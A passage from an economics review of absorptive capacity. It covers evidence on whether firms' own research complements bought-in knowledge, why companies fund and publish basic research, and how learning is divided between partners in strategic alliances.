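Suppose that new products bring in 10 percent of sales at firms that neither do their own research nor buy outside knowledge, 13 percent at firms that only do research and 12 percent at firms that only buy knowledge. The separate gains are 3 and 2 points, so if firms that do both reach 15 percent, each activity adds the same amount with or without the other. If they reach 18 percent, the activities are complements, because each adds more when combined with the other. If they reach 14 percent, the activities are substitutes, because each adds less. A firm may still do well to combine substitutes, since 14 percent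 is the highest of the four results.

When a consortium member closes its laboratory, its subscription loses value if outside knowledge and in-house research are complements, gains value if they are substitutes, and keeps its value if the figure is exactly 15 percent.

### How unseen differences mislead

Economists usually test this in two ways. The adoption test checks whether firms that make also tend to buy, after allowing for factors such as size and industry. If each activity raises the value of the other, firms should tend to do both or neither. The performance test estimates the four numbers and compares them.

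Unobserved differences between firms can produce a false positive on both tests. Suppose there is no complementarity, and firms that both make and buy would get 15 percent of their sales from new products without good management. Good management adds 10 percentage points to this share, whatever else a firm does. Of 200 firms, 100 are well run, and all of those make and buy. The other 100 are spread evenly over the four combinations of making and buying.

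The average for firms that do both is now 23 percent, because 100 of the 125 are well run. Buying outside knowledge seems to add 10 points at firms that do their own research and only 2 points at firms that don't. The adoption test also fails, because 83 percent of firms that do their own research also buy outside knowledge, compared with 50 percent of firms that don't do their own research.

Studies can also understate how well bought technology complements a firm's own research. Higgins and Rodriguez found in 2006 that drug companies whose own research was becoming less productive were more likely to acquire technology. If such companies later do badly, buying technology will seem to combine poorly with in-house research, even though the companies bought it because their research was already declining.

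Following the same firms for several years controls for differences between them that stay fixed, such as a long-standing reputation, but not for those that change, such as a new research director. The adoption test can also use a factor that directly affects only one of the two activities. If that factor changes the other activity too, the likely reason is the link between them.

### Firms with laboratories look outside more

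Some of the earliest evidence comes from an adoption test in *Complementarity and External Linkages* (Arora and Gambardella, 1990), which studied how large American, European and Japanese chemical and drug producers got into biotechnology. The firms could make agreements with other companies, work with universities, invest in new biotechnology firms or buy them outright. Firms that did more of one tended to do more of the others, even after controls for firm characteristics.

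This compares one kind of outside link with another, so it bears only indirectly on in-house research. But firms with more patents, a rough measure of what they already knew, were more active in every combination of links. In a 1994 paper, the same two economists found that in-house scientific knowledge helps a firm screen outside projects and in-house technological knowledge helps it use the ones it picks. These findings match the first and last parts of Cohen and Levinthal's definition, recognising the value of outside knowledge and applying it.

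Veugelers (1997), in *Internal Research-and-Development Expenditures and External Technology Sourcing*, studied Flemish companies that did research. Cooperating on research with other firms went with higher in-house research spending, but only in companies that had a research department with full-time staff. In those companies, contracting research out also went with higher in-house spending, though to a lesser extent. Companies that spent more in-house also cooperated more often.

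This is some of the most direct evidence against the prediction that partners will cut their own research. But Veugelers compared different companies at one time, and an ambitious company may well both hire researchers and look for partners. Ambition explains less easily why the result depends on having a full-time research department, unless such departments are themselves a sign of ambition.

### Belgian manufacturers, with both tests

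Cassiman and Veugelers ran both tests on the same firms in their 2002 working paper, *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*. The figures here come from that paper rather than the article published in *Management Science* in 2006. They used a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers, with complete answers from 269 firms that were trying to introduce new products or processes. They counted a firm as buying outside knowledge if it licensed technology, paid for outside research or advice, took over another company for its technology, or hired away skilled staff.

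The table gives the average share of 1992 sales from products that were new or substantially improved since 1990.

| | Does not buy | Buys |
|---|---|---|
| No research of its own | 14.9% (16 firms) | 9.7% (16 firms) |
| Own research | 13.5% (59 firms) | 20.5% (178 firms) |

Among firms with their own research, those that bought outside knowledge did 7.0 points better than those that did not, while among firms without research, buyers did 5.2 points worse. The 12.2-point gap between these differences is the estimate of complementarity, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.052).

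The first row covers only 32 firms, and the group that did neither is unusual. Most of its members had bought equipment or picked up knowledge informally, which Cassiman and Veugelers did not count as buying. Even so, this group's figure would have to fall from 14.9 to below 2.7 percent before the activities looked like substitutes.

With controls for size, innovation spending, exports and industry, the estimate was 12.8 points and clearly significant. It remained significant after a correction for leaving out firms that did not innovate, and after allowing for the 43 firms that reported no sales from new products.

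Cassiman and Veugelers then tried to account for unobserved differences between firms by replacing each firm's actual choice of combination with the choice predicted from its circumstances. The estimate fell to about 4 points with one prediction method and to about minus 18 with another, and neither was close to statistically significant.

They mostly attribute this to poor predictions, which were right for at most 61 percent of firms. Guessing that every firm does both would have been right for 66 percent. The second result therefore does not refute the first, but the first can no longer count as proof. A reading more favourable to the first result is that firms that rely on basic science choose to combine the two activities, and that this reliance makes the combination beneficial. Allowing for the choice would then remove the effect by explaining it. The errors are too large to tell which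 reading is right.

The adoption test found a modest correlation of 0.18 between making and buying. The correlation disappeared once Cassiman and Veugelers controlled for several firm characteristics, especially reliance on basic research. They measured that reliance by how managers rated universities and research institutes as sources of information compared with suppliers and customers. The measure therefore reflects where firms look for ideas more than whether they employ basic researchers.

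They also looked for something that should directly affect only a firm's own research, and chose the firm's ability to protect its innovations by secrecy, speed or complexity. Firms with better protection did more research, as expected, and also bought more technology, as complementarity predicts, though the second effect was weaker. The weak point is the assumption that protection directly affects only research. A firm that can keep a secret also has more reason to buy technology, because competitors will find it harder to copy what the firm builds with it.

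### Dutch manufacturers, with amounts spent

A yes-or-no measure of research treats a firm with two researchers the same as one with two thousand. Lokshin, Belderbos and Carree (2006), in *Internal and external R&D*, used the amounts that 304 Dutch manufacturers spent from 1996 to 2001 on in-house research and on research they paid others to do. They related each firm's labour productivity (value added per employee) to its research spending in the previous year, allowing for lasting differences between firms.

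Their main lesson is that the result depends on the form of the equation. The simplest version multiplies the two kinds of research spending together to test whether the combination adds anything, and there they found almost no effect, with a coefficient of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.16. When they added squared terms, which let the return on each kind of research fall as a firm does more of it, the coefficient rose to 2.58, with a standard error of 0.80.

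Firms that spend a lot on research tend to do both internal and external research, and they also face diminishing returns. If an equation has no squared terms, those diminishing returns can look like an effect of combining the two. Some earlier findings of substitution, such as those in Basant and Fikkert's 1996 study of research and licensing in Indian firms, may have this problem.

Suppose a firm pays outsiders for research worth 2 percent of its value added, the average in the sample. The next table uses the estimates to show roughly how much this raises the firm's productivity a year later.

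| In-house research, as a share of value added | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 9% (the sample average) | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.1% |

In the first year, a firm that does no research of its own gets almost no return on the money it spends on outside knowledge, while the average firm gets about five times as much.

But the size of the effect depends on the statistical method. The figure of 2.58 comes from a method that uses differences in productivity levels between firms as well as changes within each firm. The two methods that use only the changes within firms gave 2.00, which was barely significant, and 0.86, which was not significant. These two guard better against the problem of the well-run firm in the invented example, but they have less information to work with. *The Productivity Effects of Internal and External R&D* (2008), the journal version, still concludes that outside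 research raises productivity only when a firm does enough research itself.

On Cohen and Levinthal's account, contracted research is also one of the easier kinds to absorb, so if in-house research matters even there, it should matter more for a consortium's general results. The little evidence on this comparison points the same way. Schmiedeberg found in 2008 that German manufacturers' own research clearly complemented joint research with partners, but she doubted that it complemented research they contracted out. Her doubts conflict with the Dutch result on contracts, but a consortium member's situation is closer to joint research.

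### Drug companies, where the answer changes with size

Hagedoorn and Wang suggested in *Is there complementarity or substitutability between internal and external R&D strategies?* (a 2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2012) that both camps could be right. They followed 83 established drug companies from 1986 to 2000, while biotechnology was changing how companies discover medicines. They counted each company's biotechnology patents and recorded whether it had formed research alliances with new biotechnology firms or bought any of them. They controlled for fixed differences between companies and for how much each had patented before 1986.

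In-house and outside research were substitutes at low levels of in-house spending and complements at high levels. The switch came between about 886 and 1,364 in yearly research spending, presumably in millions of dollars, and the results were inconclusive between those points. The findings held when alliances and acquisitions were counted separately. But the test was lenient, accepting a one-in-ten risk of a false positive, and a company's research director or strategy could have changed in ways that the method misses.

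Hagedoorn and Wang suggest that companies with small research budgets lack the staff to select and absorb outside technology, so acquiring it while also doing their own research overstretches them. This explanation does not fit the 1989 equation, in which the first units of research add the most to what a firm can learn. It fits better with Grünfeld's S-shaped curve, but even that curve gives small laboratories a small benefit from outside knowledge, whereas substitution requires that more of one lowers the return on the other.

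Hagedoorn and Wang's finding for small budgets may be partly a result of how they measured the effect. They compared percentage changes in patents, whereas the definition with four numbers compares amounts. In the earlier illustration with 100 units of outside knowledge, a firm with 5 units of its own research gains 33 units from outside, and a firm with 40 gains 80. Measured in amounts, research and outside knowledge are complements. But the small firm's knowledge grows almost eightfold and the large firm's only threefold, so research and outside knowledge would appear to be substitutes in a test that uses percentages.

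The finding for large budgets is more robust. If outside research raises a large laboratory's patents by a larger percentage than a small one's, it also raises them by a larger number, as long as a firm's own research and outside research both increase patents.

### Too much leakage, and catching up

*The knowledge spillover of innovation* (Audretsch and Belitski, 2022) studied 15,430 British firms between 2002 and 2014. It measured unpurchased spillovers from other firms' research in the same region, both inside and outside each firm's industry. A firm's own research at first increased the benefit it got from these spillovers. Past a certain level of spillovers, the relationship with innovation turned negative, and at the highest levels firms with and without research were about equally likely to innovate or imitate.

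Cohen and Levinthal's model implies that a laboratory becomes more valuable as more knowledge leaks. Audretsch and Belitski found the reverse, which they explain by firms losing their own discoveries to imitators. Their study covers far more firms than the others, with 19,510 observations, but most firms appear only once, so they could rarely observe what happened after a firm changed its research.

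Evidence on whole industries also links research to learning. In *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen found that research helps industries catch up with leaders abroad. They add that studies confined to the United States may underestimate the return to research because they leave out this catching up.

The result is for whole industries, so it cannot show that the firms doing the research were also the ones learning from abroad. The three economists also found that education and skills played a large part in productivity growth, while trade had only a small effect. Some of the learning may therefore depend on well-trained people, whether or not they work in a laboratory.

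Distance from the leader also matters for firms that place research abroad. Belderbos, Lokshin and Sadowski (2015), in *The returns to foreign R&D*, found that foreign and domestic research were complements when the home country was behind the technological frontier in the firm's industry. When the home country was at the frontier, domestic research was the main source of productivity growth. A leading firm has less to learn from others, so its own laboratory is useful mainly for what it discovers.

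### When one replaces the other

Other economists have found that a firm's own research and outside knowledge can substitute for each other. Hagedoorn and Wang report that Laursen and Salter found in 2006 that British manufacturers' own research and their search for ideas outside the firm partly substituted for each other. A firm that draws on many customers, suppliers and universities may need less research of its own to reach the same result. Blonigen and Taylor found in 2000 that American electronics and electrical equipment firms with higher research intensity made fewer acquisitions, which suggests that firms chose between developing technology themselves and buying it.

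Some of this disagreement is about words. Watkins and Paff found in 2009 that when tax rules made in-house research or outside basic research relatively cheaper, firms shifted spending toward the cheaper kind. Tax changes are better evidence than most because firms do not choose them. But this finding is about where firms spend their money, while the definition with four numbers is about what that spending earns. In-house research and outside knowledge can compete for the same budget and still make each other more productive. In the invented consortium with a budget of 20 per member, for example, members moved money from their laboratories to the pool as absorption became easier, even though a member with a bigger laboratory could still use more of the pool.

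Whether outside knowledge pays more for firms that do their own research also depends partly on the industry and on what the firm buys. Audretsch, Menkveld and Thurik (1996) found that in-house and outside research were substitutes in low-technology industries but not in high-technology ones. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is harder to absorb. A firm that acquires another company may also gain its researchers, and so a second laboratory as well as the knowledge.

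In-house and outside research are most likely to be complements when the firm already has a staffed research department, works in a science-based field, and acquires knowledge that it still has to develop. They are more likely to be substitutes when the field is simple, the outside technology is nearly ready to use, or the firm's own research is too small to help it choose and adapt that technology. Both have diminishing returns, so a very large outside budget can lose money even at a firm with a strong laboratory.

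A member of a consortium in microelectronics or drugs fits the first description, and the Dutch and Flemish results suggest that it would be unwise to close its laboratory. They leave open how far it could cut its research. Most of these comparisons are between firms that did more research and firms that did less, and the closest case to a firm that has closed its laboratory and relies on bought technology is a group of 16 Belgian manufacturers.

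## Why do companies pay for basic research and publish it?

Companies spend most of their research money on developing products, but some also pay for basic research, the kind Arrow expected private firms to neglect most. A company that publishes the results seems to be giving its competitors something it paid for.

Companies publish a great deal. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied more than 4,000 publicly traded American companies that did research and held at least one patent. They counted 452,297 scientific papers from 1980 to 2006 with at least one author who worked for one of these companies. About 55 percent of the companies published a paper at some point, so any explanation of why companies publish also has to allow for the many that never did.

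The explanation affects what kind of laboratory a consortium member needs. If a company must take part in science to use scientific findings, a good engineering department will not be enough.

### Companies with many products

Nelson argued in 1959 that nobody can predict where basic research will lead, so a company that sells many kinds of products is more likely to have a use for the results.

Suppose a project costs $30 million and will produce one finding, worth $100 million to a company in the right industry. Ten industries are equally likely to be the right one. A company in one of them can expect $10 million from the project and should not pay for it, while a company in five can expect $50 million and should. Breadth matters more than size, since even a very large company with a single product has only one chance in ten of being in the right industry.

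DuPont did business in textiles, cars and military equipment, and all three industries found uses for the nylon its researchers discovered. Xerox's PARC laboratory invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft profited most from it.

Xerox could in principle have licensed the idea to companies in other industries. If licensing worked well, a company's breadth would hardly matter, but licensing works badly for basic findings, for the reasons Arrow gave. Nelson's explanation is therefore strongest where knowledge is hard to sell.

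It also leaves out publication. A diversified company could keep a finding secret while its divisions worked out which of them could use it.

### A ticket to other people's science

AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises a 1990 article by Nathan Rosenberg, who thought that companies which can plan far ahead are the most likely to do basic research, but that some of it happens by accident. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs, for example, won a Nobel Prize after they traced stray noise in a radio antenna to radiation left over from the early universe. Rosenberg also suggested that company scientists may have goals of their own, and that a company whose main customer is a government may do basic research to prove its competence.

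His most influential answer is close to Cohen and Levinthal's. The best way to keep up with a research community may be to belong to it, and basic research is a company's ticket of admission. The company pays for the research mainly to gain access to other scientists' discoveries.

Doing basic research helps a company understand new work, because the background needed at the edge of a science is itself recent research. Cohen and Levinthal argue that varied knowledge also helps when nobody can tell which field the next useful idea will come from, because the idea is more likely to connect with something familiar. This resembles Nelson's argument, with a broad range of expertise in place of a broad range of products. For Cohen and Levinthal, absorptive capacity also includes knowing who has which expertise and who could help with a problem, which people usually learn by working in a field.

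Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management*, argues that companies publish in order to link up with other research organisations. A paper signals that the company's scientists have know-how beyond what they published, and it builds the reputation they need to trade knowledge with other scientists. Competitors may learn from a paper that a new material exists and how it behaves, but they may still need months of practice to make it. If so, publication gives away less than Arrow's account suggests, and the unpublished know-how is what other laboratories want to trade for.

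Freedom to publish also helps companies hire. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi cite Scott Stern's 2004 work to support the idea that companies attract more talented researchers when they let them publish. Those researchers can then follow the latest science for their employer. But a company would still have reason to publish, whether to hire or to impress investors, customers or government agencies, even if it had nothing to learn from outsiders. The number of papers a company publishes is therefore weak evidence that it publishes in order to learn from them.

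A company could lose money on its own findings and still profit from its basic research group. Suppose, for illustration, that the group costs $20 million a year, its findings earn $12 million, and its papers cost the company another $4 million by helping competitors. Counting only its own findings, the group loses $12 million a year. If its scientists also bring in outside findings worth $18 million that the company would otherwise have missed, the group makes a profit of $6 million.

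The company could save the $4 million by keeping the group's work secret. But it would lose more than it saved if over $4 million of the $18 million came from outside scientists who talk to the group only because it publishes.

### Drug companies

Drug discovery depends heavily on university science, so if doing basic research gives a company access to outside scientists, as Rosenberg argued, that access should be especially valuable there. In a 1998 study of drug companies, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used the papers that company scientists wrote with publicly funded scientists as a sign of how connected each company was. This measure suits Rosenberg's idea better than a simple count of papers, because coauthors have normally exchanged more than the paper contains.

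*Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (Lim, 2000) cites a study by Henderson and Cockburn to support the view that basic research leads to more patents for drug companies. In an earlier paper (1994), Henderson and Cockburn found that companies whose internal practices encouraged links with outside scientists were much more successful at discovering drugs.

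Lim found a similar pattern among individual researchers. Among researchers at Merck and DuPont with the same number of papers, those who published a larger fraction in basic science journals obtained more patents. At these two companies, patents correlated most strongly with papers in basic chemistry.

It is much harder to show that the connections cause the success. A company with excellent scientists will probably discover more drugs and also attract university co-authors more easily. A company that works on diseases university scientists already understand well may have more joint papers and easier targets. Some papers may result from success, since drug companies routinely publish clinical studies to convince doctors that a medicine works. The evidence fits the ticket explanation, but it doesn't show that a company would discover more drugs by hiring a few academic co-authors.

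### Chip makers that did little basic research

Lim found the opposite pattern among researchers at IBM, AT&T and Intel. Those who published a larger fraction of their papers in basic journals were less likely to patent, which Lim attributes to a trade-off between basic and applied work. Basic research may still have been useful to these companies, because a gatekeeper who spends time reading and discussing other people's science may have few patents but help colleagues obtain many.

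A comparison of whole companies is harder to reconcile with the ticket explanation. Lim used scientific papers and patents from 1985 to 1997 to measure how concentrated basic research, applied research and innovation were among companies in each industry. In pharmaceuticals, basic research and innovation were about equally concentrated. In semiconductors, basic research was far more concentrated than innovation. A few companies wrote most of the basic papers, but many others also innovated. Applied research was no more concentrated than innovation in either industry. Because knowledge leaks easily between chip makers, Lim concluded that many of them benefit from other people's research without doing much basic research themselves.

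The conclusion rests partly on inference, because published papers leave out research that companies keep to themselves and patents are only a rough measure of innovation. Lim's case study of copper wiring in chips gives more direct evidence. Chip makers other than IBM relied on outside knowledge, mainly from IBM, and their own earlier research did not fully explain how well they absorbed it. Their connections to universities, other companies and research consortia also mattered. They did not need a science-oriented research environment as long as they stayed connected in some other way.

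Lim separates general knowledge of a scientific discipline from knowledge specific to a technical problem. A company's own research is a good way to absorb general knowledge, but companies have other ways to absorb problem-specific knowledge. Much of what the followers needed to know about copper was presumably problem-specific, since IBM had already turned the science into a method for making chips. IBM, as the pioneer, depended more on general science.

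On this reading, the value of basic research to a company depends on whether it wants to be first. A company that is content to follow can learn from the leader, its suppliers or a consortium, and needs engineers more than scientists. The drug industry may be different because a new medicine often builds directly on a scientific advance, and a patent can stop followers from copying it.

### The retreat from corporate science

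At its peak in the late 1960s, AT&T's Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates, and its former staff include 14 Nobel Prize winners. Companies have since cut back on science. In the sample from *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, companies that published averaged about 60 percent fewer papers in 2006 than in 1980, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

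Part of the fall came from newer companies that published little. But companies that published between 1980 and 1985 also cut their output by about a quarter per decade, from around 19 papers a year to about 14. IBM's papers rose from 594 in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992 and then fell to 602 in 2006. Its patents rose from 853 in 1992 to 3,626 in 2006, when it obtained about six patents for every paper.

The fall was larger in higher-impact journals. The number of papers fell by about a third in the top quarter of journals by impact and hardly changed in the bottom quarter. A separate check found a similar decline among European companies from 1997 to 2007.

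Companies might publish less because research has become more expensive, because it earns them less, or because they still do it but keep the results secret. Higher research costs should make a company's existing scientific knowledge more valuable, because it would cost more to replace, while lower returns should make it less valuable. Arora and colleagues found that the value of a company's scientific papers, as implied by its share price or by what a buyer paid for it, fell over the period, while the value of its patents did not. Salaries do not suggest higher costs either, since the pay premium for a doctorate over a first degree stayed at roughly 50 percent in engineering and 30 percent in the life sciences between 1973 and 2006.

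Greater secrecy is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in company papers. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn a quarter to a half of their performance points through patents. They patented more and made far fewer technical disclosures, most of which had reported small improvements. Arora and colleagues reason that pressure to patent should mainly reduce papers on applied research, whereas the decline was mostly in high-quality papers. However, the best papers may also be the most useful to competitors, so a company worried about leaks might hold those back first.

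Spending figures do not depend on what companies choose to publish. In the United States, research fell from 28 percent of corporate research and development spending in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009. The amount spent on research can rise while its share falls, and companies judge for themselves what counts as research. Still, the papers, prices and spending together make it more likely that companies retreated from research than that they only changed their publishing habits.

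### Why science came to earn companies less

Inventors don't seem to have needed science any less than before. Arora and colleagues found no sign that inventions in general relied less on science or used older science. They also point out that robotics and artificial intelligence build on advances in statistics, computer science and engineering. In 2007, though, *The Economist* suggested that computer companies now innovated mostly by rearranging existing technology, and gave Apple's iPod as an example.

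Companies may instead have become worse at profiting from science that remained useful. Many had narrowed their business, which weakened Nelson's reason for doing basic research. Investors may have pressed managers for quicker profits. Competition may also have increased, so that a published finding helped more rivals.

In the 1989 equation, the better a rival can absorb a company's findings, the more the rival's use of them harms the company. Basic research can therefore become unprofitable because competitors have become better at learning from the company's scientists, even if those scientists are as good as ever at learning from outsiders.

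Arora and colleagues list these possibilities but don't test which mattered most. The explanation with the most evidence from other work is that companies found it easier to buy inventions. In a survey of more than 6,000 American companies, 49 percent of those that innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product had come from an outside source.

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, argue that universities and the start-ups they produce came to supply research in a form that large companies could absorb more easily. American universities filed about 5,000 patent applications in 1995 and more than 20,000 in 2015, and start-ups founded on university inventions rose from under 200 a year to more than 900. The article also describes 2017 work by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, who found that corporate patents increasingly cited papers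 by outside scientists and cited the company's own papers less.

In the invented example, suppose start-ups begin to sell many of the same outside findings as finished inventions. Outside science is worth as much to the company as before, but the company can now gain $10 million a year from it without any scientists of its own. Its research group adds only the other $8 million, so the group's yearly profit of $6 million becomes a loss of $4 million.

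Companies' retreat from research is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's theory, which implies that a company needs less research of its own when outside knowledge is easier to use. The companies also did not retreat from development. Those that wrote fewer papers were taking out more patents, so they still had technical staff who could adapt what they bought. They were much more like a consortium member that closes its science group than one that closes its whole laboratory.

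### Science when there was little to absorb

The history before 1980 only partly fits the ticket explanation. In the 1870s and 1880s the leading American companies mostly relied on outside inventors and set up laboratories to judge what they bought. The Pennsylvania Railroad opened one at Altoona in 1876 to test supplies such as steel rails and lubricating oils. The railroad quickly adopted important inventions, most of them from independent inventors such as George Westinghouse. Its laboratory helped it choose and use outside technology, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect, but did no basic research.

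Basic research in companies came later, between the world wars. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, argue that companies wanted to exploit new scientific advances when academic research in the United States was underdeveloped. These companies seem to have done science partly because too few others were doing it. This suggests that absorbing other people's science was not their main purpose, since one would then expect them to do the most research where there was the most to absorb.

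The decades after the Second World War fit Rosenberg's view more easily. Federal support for university research grew more than sixfold in real terms between 1955 and 1965, and companies such as AT&T, IBM, Merck and Xerox employed thousands of scientists in the same period. But universities also trained the people these companies hired. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* centres its model on this role. In the model, universities first supply the scientists who make large corporate laboratories possible, and later supply the start-ups that make those laboratories unattractive.

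In that model, companies do not always choose the right balance for society. A company has to share the profits of a start-up's invention with the start-up, which can lead it to do too much research in-house. But it can profit from a start-up's invention even when other companies have similar ones on offer, because it may take customers from its rivals. Society needs only one such invention to reach the market. When start-ups are plentiful, large companies may therefore buy too many similar inventions and neglect research that only they would do. Arora and colleagues suggest that the United States may have moved from too much corporate research to too little over the previous 25 years, though they infer this from the model rather than measure it.

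We cannot tell from share prices whether companies cut research too far for their own good. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about lockout, a company without scientists may not notice the advances it is missing, and its investors are unlikely to know more.

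## What decides which partner in an alliance learns more?

In an alliance, firms work together on something, such as a new product, while remaining separate companies. Two companies with equally good laboratories can join the same alliance and learn very different amounts from it. The 1989 equation does little to explain this difference, because it gives firms that do the same amount of research the same absorbed share, whoever they are learning from.

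### Learning from a particular partner

Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, objected that the usual definition of absorptive capacity treats a firm as equally able to learn from every other organisation. They instead studied pairs of firms and defined relative absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to learn from a particular partner. They argued that this ability depends on how much basic knowledge the two firms share, how similar their organisations are, and how familiar the learner is with the partner's commercial problems.

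A drug company whose chemists have never worked with proteins will struggle to follow a partner that makes protein drugs, however much it spends on chemistry. If both companies run projects and pay researchers in similar ways, each can more easily see how the other gets things done. A company that knows which customers its partner wants to serve can also better judge how a finding could be used.

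In the invented formula for the absorbed share, x/(x + 10), this means that the 10 changes with the partner. Suppose it is 2.5 for a partner in the same field and 40 for one in a distant field. A firm that does 10 units of research absorbs 80 percent of what the close partner shares and 20 percent of what the distant one shares. To absorb 80 percent from the distant partner, it would have to do 160 units, sixteen times as much, so finding another partner would usually be cheaper.

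Lane and Lubatkin tested the idea on alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. They measured learning with survey questions, according to Sampson (2007) in *R&D Alliances and Firm Performance*. The more journals in which both companies' employees had published, the more the pharmaceutical company learned. Alliances also tended to succeed more when the companies had similar pay schemes and organisational structures. Research spending was a weaker predictor of learning. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2010), quoted in the note *Relative absorptive capacity*, conclude that similarity between firms matters more than R&D when knowledge passes between them.

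The weak link between a company's total research budget and what it learns does not mean that the company can do without a laboratory. The budget covers many subjects unrelated to a given alliance, which would explain why it predicts learning badly. Journals in common with a partner are a sign that the company has scientists who work in the partner's field, and it has them because it does research there. The survey answers are weaker evidence, since managers who get on well with a partner may also say that they learned a lot from it.

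Hoang and Rothaermel studied joint projects between large pharmaceutical firms and biotechnology companies. They found that experience with the same partner had a slightly negative effect, contrary to what they expected, though the result was only marginally significant.

Similarity between partners' knowledge may explain why one pair learns more than another, but it can't explain why one partner learns more than the other, because company A's knowledge resembles company B's to the same degree that B's resembles A's.

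### Learning races

Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, closely studied nine alliances and found that some partners learned much better than others. He explained the difference by intent (whether a firm joined in order to learn), receptivity (whether its people are ready to learn) and transparency (how easily its partner can observe its skills). A firm that wants to learn more than its partner should be receptive and keep its own operations hard to see.

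*Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) repeats one of Hamel's examples. An executive at an American maker of industrial products told Hamel that over a 20-year alliance his company had taught a Japanese firm the business and its process technology, and now had to compete with that firm outside Japan. Hamel concluded that how long an alliance lasts may be a poor measure of its success. He studied only nine alliances, so his work can show how this happens but not how often.

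In *The dynamics of learning alliances*, Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) explain the race to learn by what each firm stands to gain. *The Scope of Alliances*, a companion article by Khanna, defines private benefits as those that go to only some of the partners and common benefits as those that go to all of them together. A firm gets a private benefit when it applies what it learned to its other businesses, while profit from a jointly developed product is a common benefit. Khanna and his co-authors argue that competition inside an alliance is fiercest for firms whose private benefits are large compared with the common ones. They trace this ratio to relative scope, roughly how much of a firm's business the alliance covers, because a firm with many businesses outside the alliance has more places to use what it learns.

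An invented example shows how a partner can lose interest in an alliance. Two firms each spend $1 million a month on the alliance. Once both have mastered each other's technology, they can launch a product that earns each of them $10 million. What each firm learns is also worth $15 million in its other businesses. One firm needs 6 months to learn, and the other needs 18.

At the start, the quick learner expects to spend $18 million and earn $25 million. After six months it already has the $15 million. Staying until its partner catches up would cost another $12 million and bring in only $10 million, reducing its profit from $9 million to $7 million. So it leaves, or stays in name only and moves its best engineers elsewhere. The slow learner has spent $6 million and has a third of the knowledge and no product.

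If the slow learner has a better laboratory and needs only 12 months, the quick learner has to spend $6 million more to get its $10 million. It therefore stays, and both firms make $13 million before the cost of the better laboratory. The slow learner's greater ability to learn keeps its partner in the alliance. Larger common benefits would do the same. If the product were worth $20 million to each firm, the quick learner would wait the full 18 months.

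The arithmetic assumes both firms know from the start what they will learn and when. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, made a similar criticism of Khanna and his co-authors. He found their concepts interesting but thought their reliance on simple economic models left the framework somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances.

### Bargaining while staying

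A quick learner can also profit from its lead without leaving the alliance, because the partners have to divide what they earn together. This is central to Arora and colleagues' model of alliances, in which two firms decide whether to share knowledge, at some cost to both, and then bargain over the proceeds. They cannot settle the division in advance because nobody can describe the new knowledge well enough to write a contract about it.

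Let V be the value of finishing the project together. Let o₁ be what the quick learner could earn from its new knowledge if it walked out, and o₂ the same for the slow learner. If the partners split evenly whatever they gain by staying together, then

slow learner's share = (V + o₂ − o₁) / 2

Suppose V is 100 and sharing knowledge costs each firm 30. If neither can earn anything by walking out, each gets 50 and makes a profit of 20. If the quick learner can earn 50 elsewhere and the slow learner nothing, the slow learner gets 25 and loses 5. The slow learner can foresee this, so it refuses to share, and neither firm earns anything.

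If the slow learner is strong enough on its own to earn 20 by leaving the alliance, it gets 35 by staying, which is a profit of 5, and the alliance goes ahead. Its laboratory pays for itself if the extra strength cost less than 5, even though the firm never leaves. The slow learner therefore has a reason to do research besides absorbing its partner's knowledge.

The quick learner has more to gain from a deal, 35 in this case, so it may prefer to limit what it could do with the partner's knowledge. If it sets that limit at 30, the split is again 65 to 35. Arora and colleagues think this may be why companies such as Intel, Toyota and Cisco put up internal barriers that stop knowledge from spreading, and why Toyota was willing to teach lean manufacturing to General Motors, a competitor.

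Nypro and Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, apparently had no such solution to the problem in their alliance. They were developing single-use moulds for disposable contact lenses, which required a lot of joint problem-solving, but Nypro's senior managers opposed merging the engineering teams more fully. Much of Nypro's technology consisted of trade secrets, and the managers worried that Vistakon's engineers might learn them and take jobs with Nypro's competitors. Vistakon itself might also develop another way to make lenses, or use its knowledge of Nypro's process to push down prices in later contracts.

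### What patent citations show

A patent lists the earlier patents on which the invention builds, and Mowery and colleagues used these lists to measure learning. A firm's cross-citation rate is the share of citations in its patents that are to its partner's patents. A rise in this rate after the alliance suggests that the firm has taken up its partner's technology. They compared the rates before and after 792 alliances that began in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American member. For comparison, they drew 858 random pairs of firms from the same group, excluding any pair with a recorded alliance.

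On average, the allied pairs' rates rose no more than those of the other pairs, but the size of the change, ignoring direction, was about 0.6 percentage points larger in allied pairs. That is substantial, since the average pair's combined rate was under 0.6 percent before the alliance. The combined rate rose in only 191 of the 792 alliances and fell or stayed the same in the rest. The averages in the paper imply that the total fall was a little over half the total rise. A single pair, whose rate dropped by 50 percentage points, accounts for almost a quarter of the total fall, so a few firms with very few citations probably had a large influence on the figures.

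Mowery and colleagues then looked at who learned more in the 191 alliances where the rate rose. Firms that had cited their partner more before the alliance increased their citations by more. Research spending as a share of sales made no clear difference, and larger firms learned less. This agrees with Lane and Lubatkin, and the measure doesn't rely on managers' opinions. But firms that already often cite each other have more citations to gain or lose, and the test mostly left out those that lost them.

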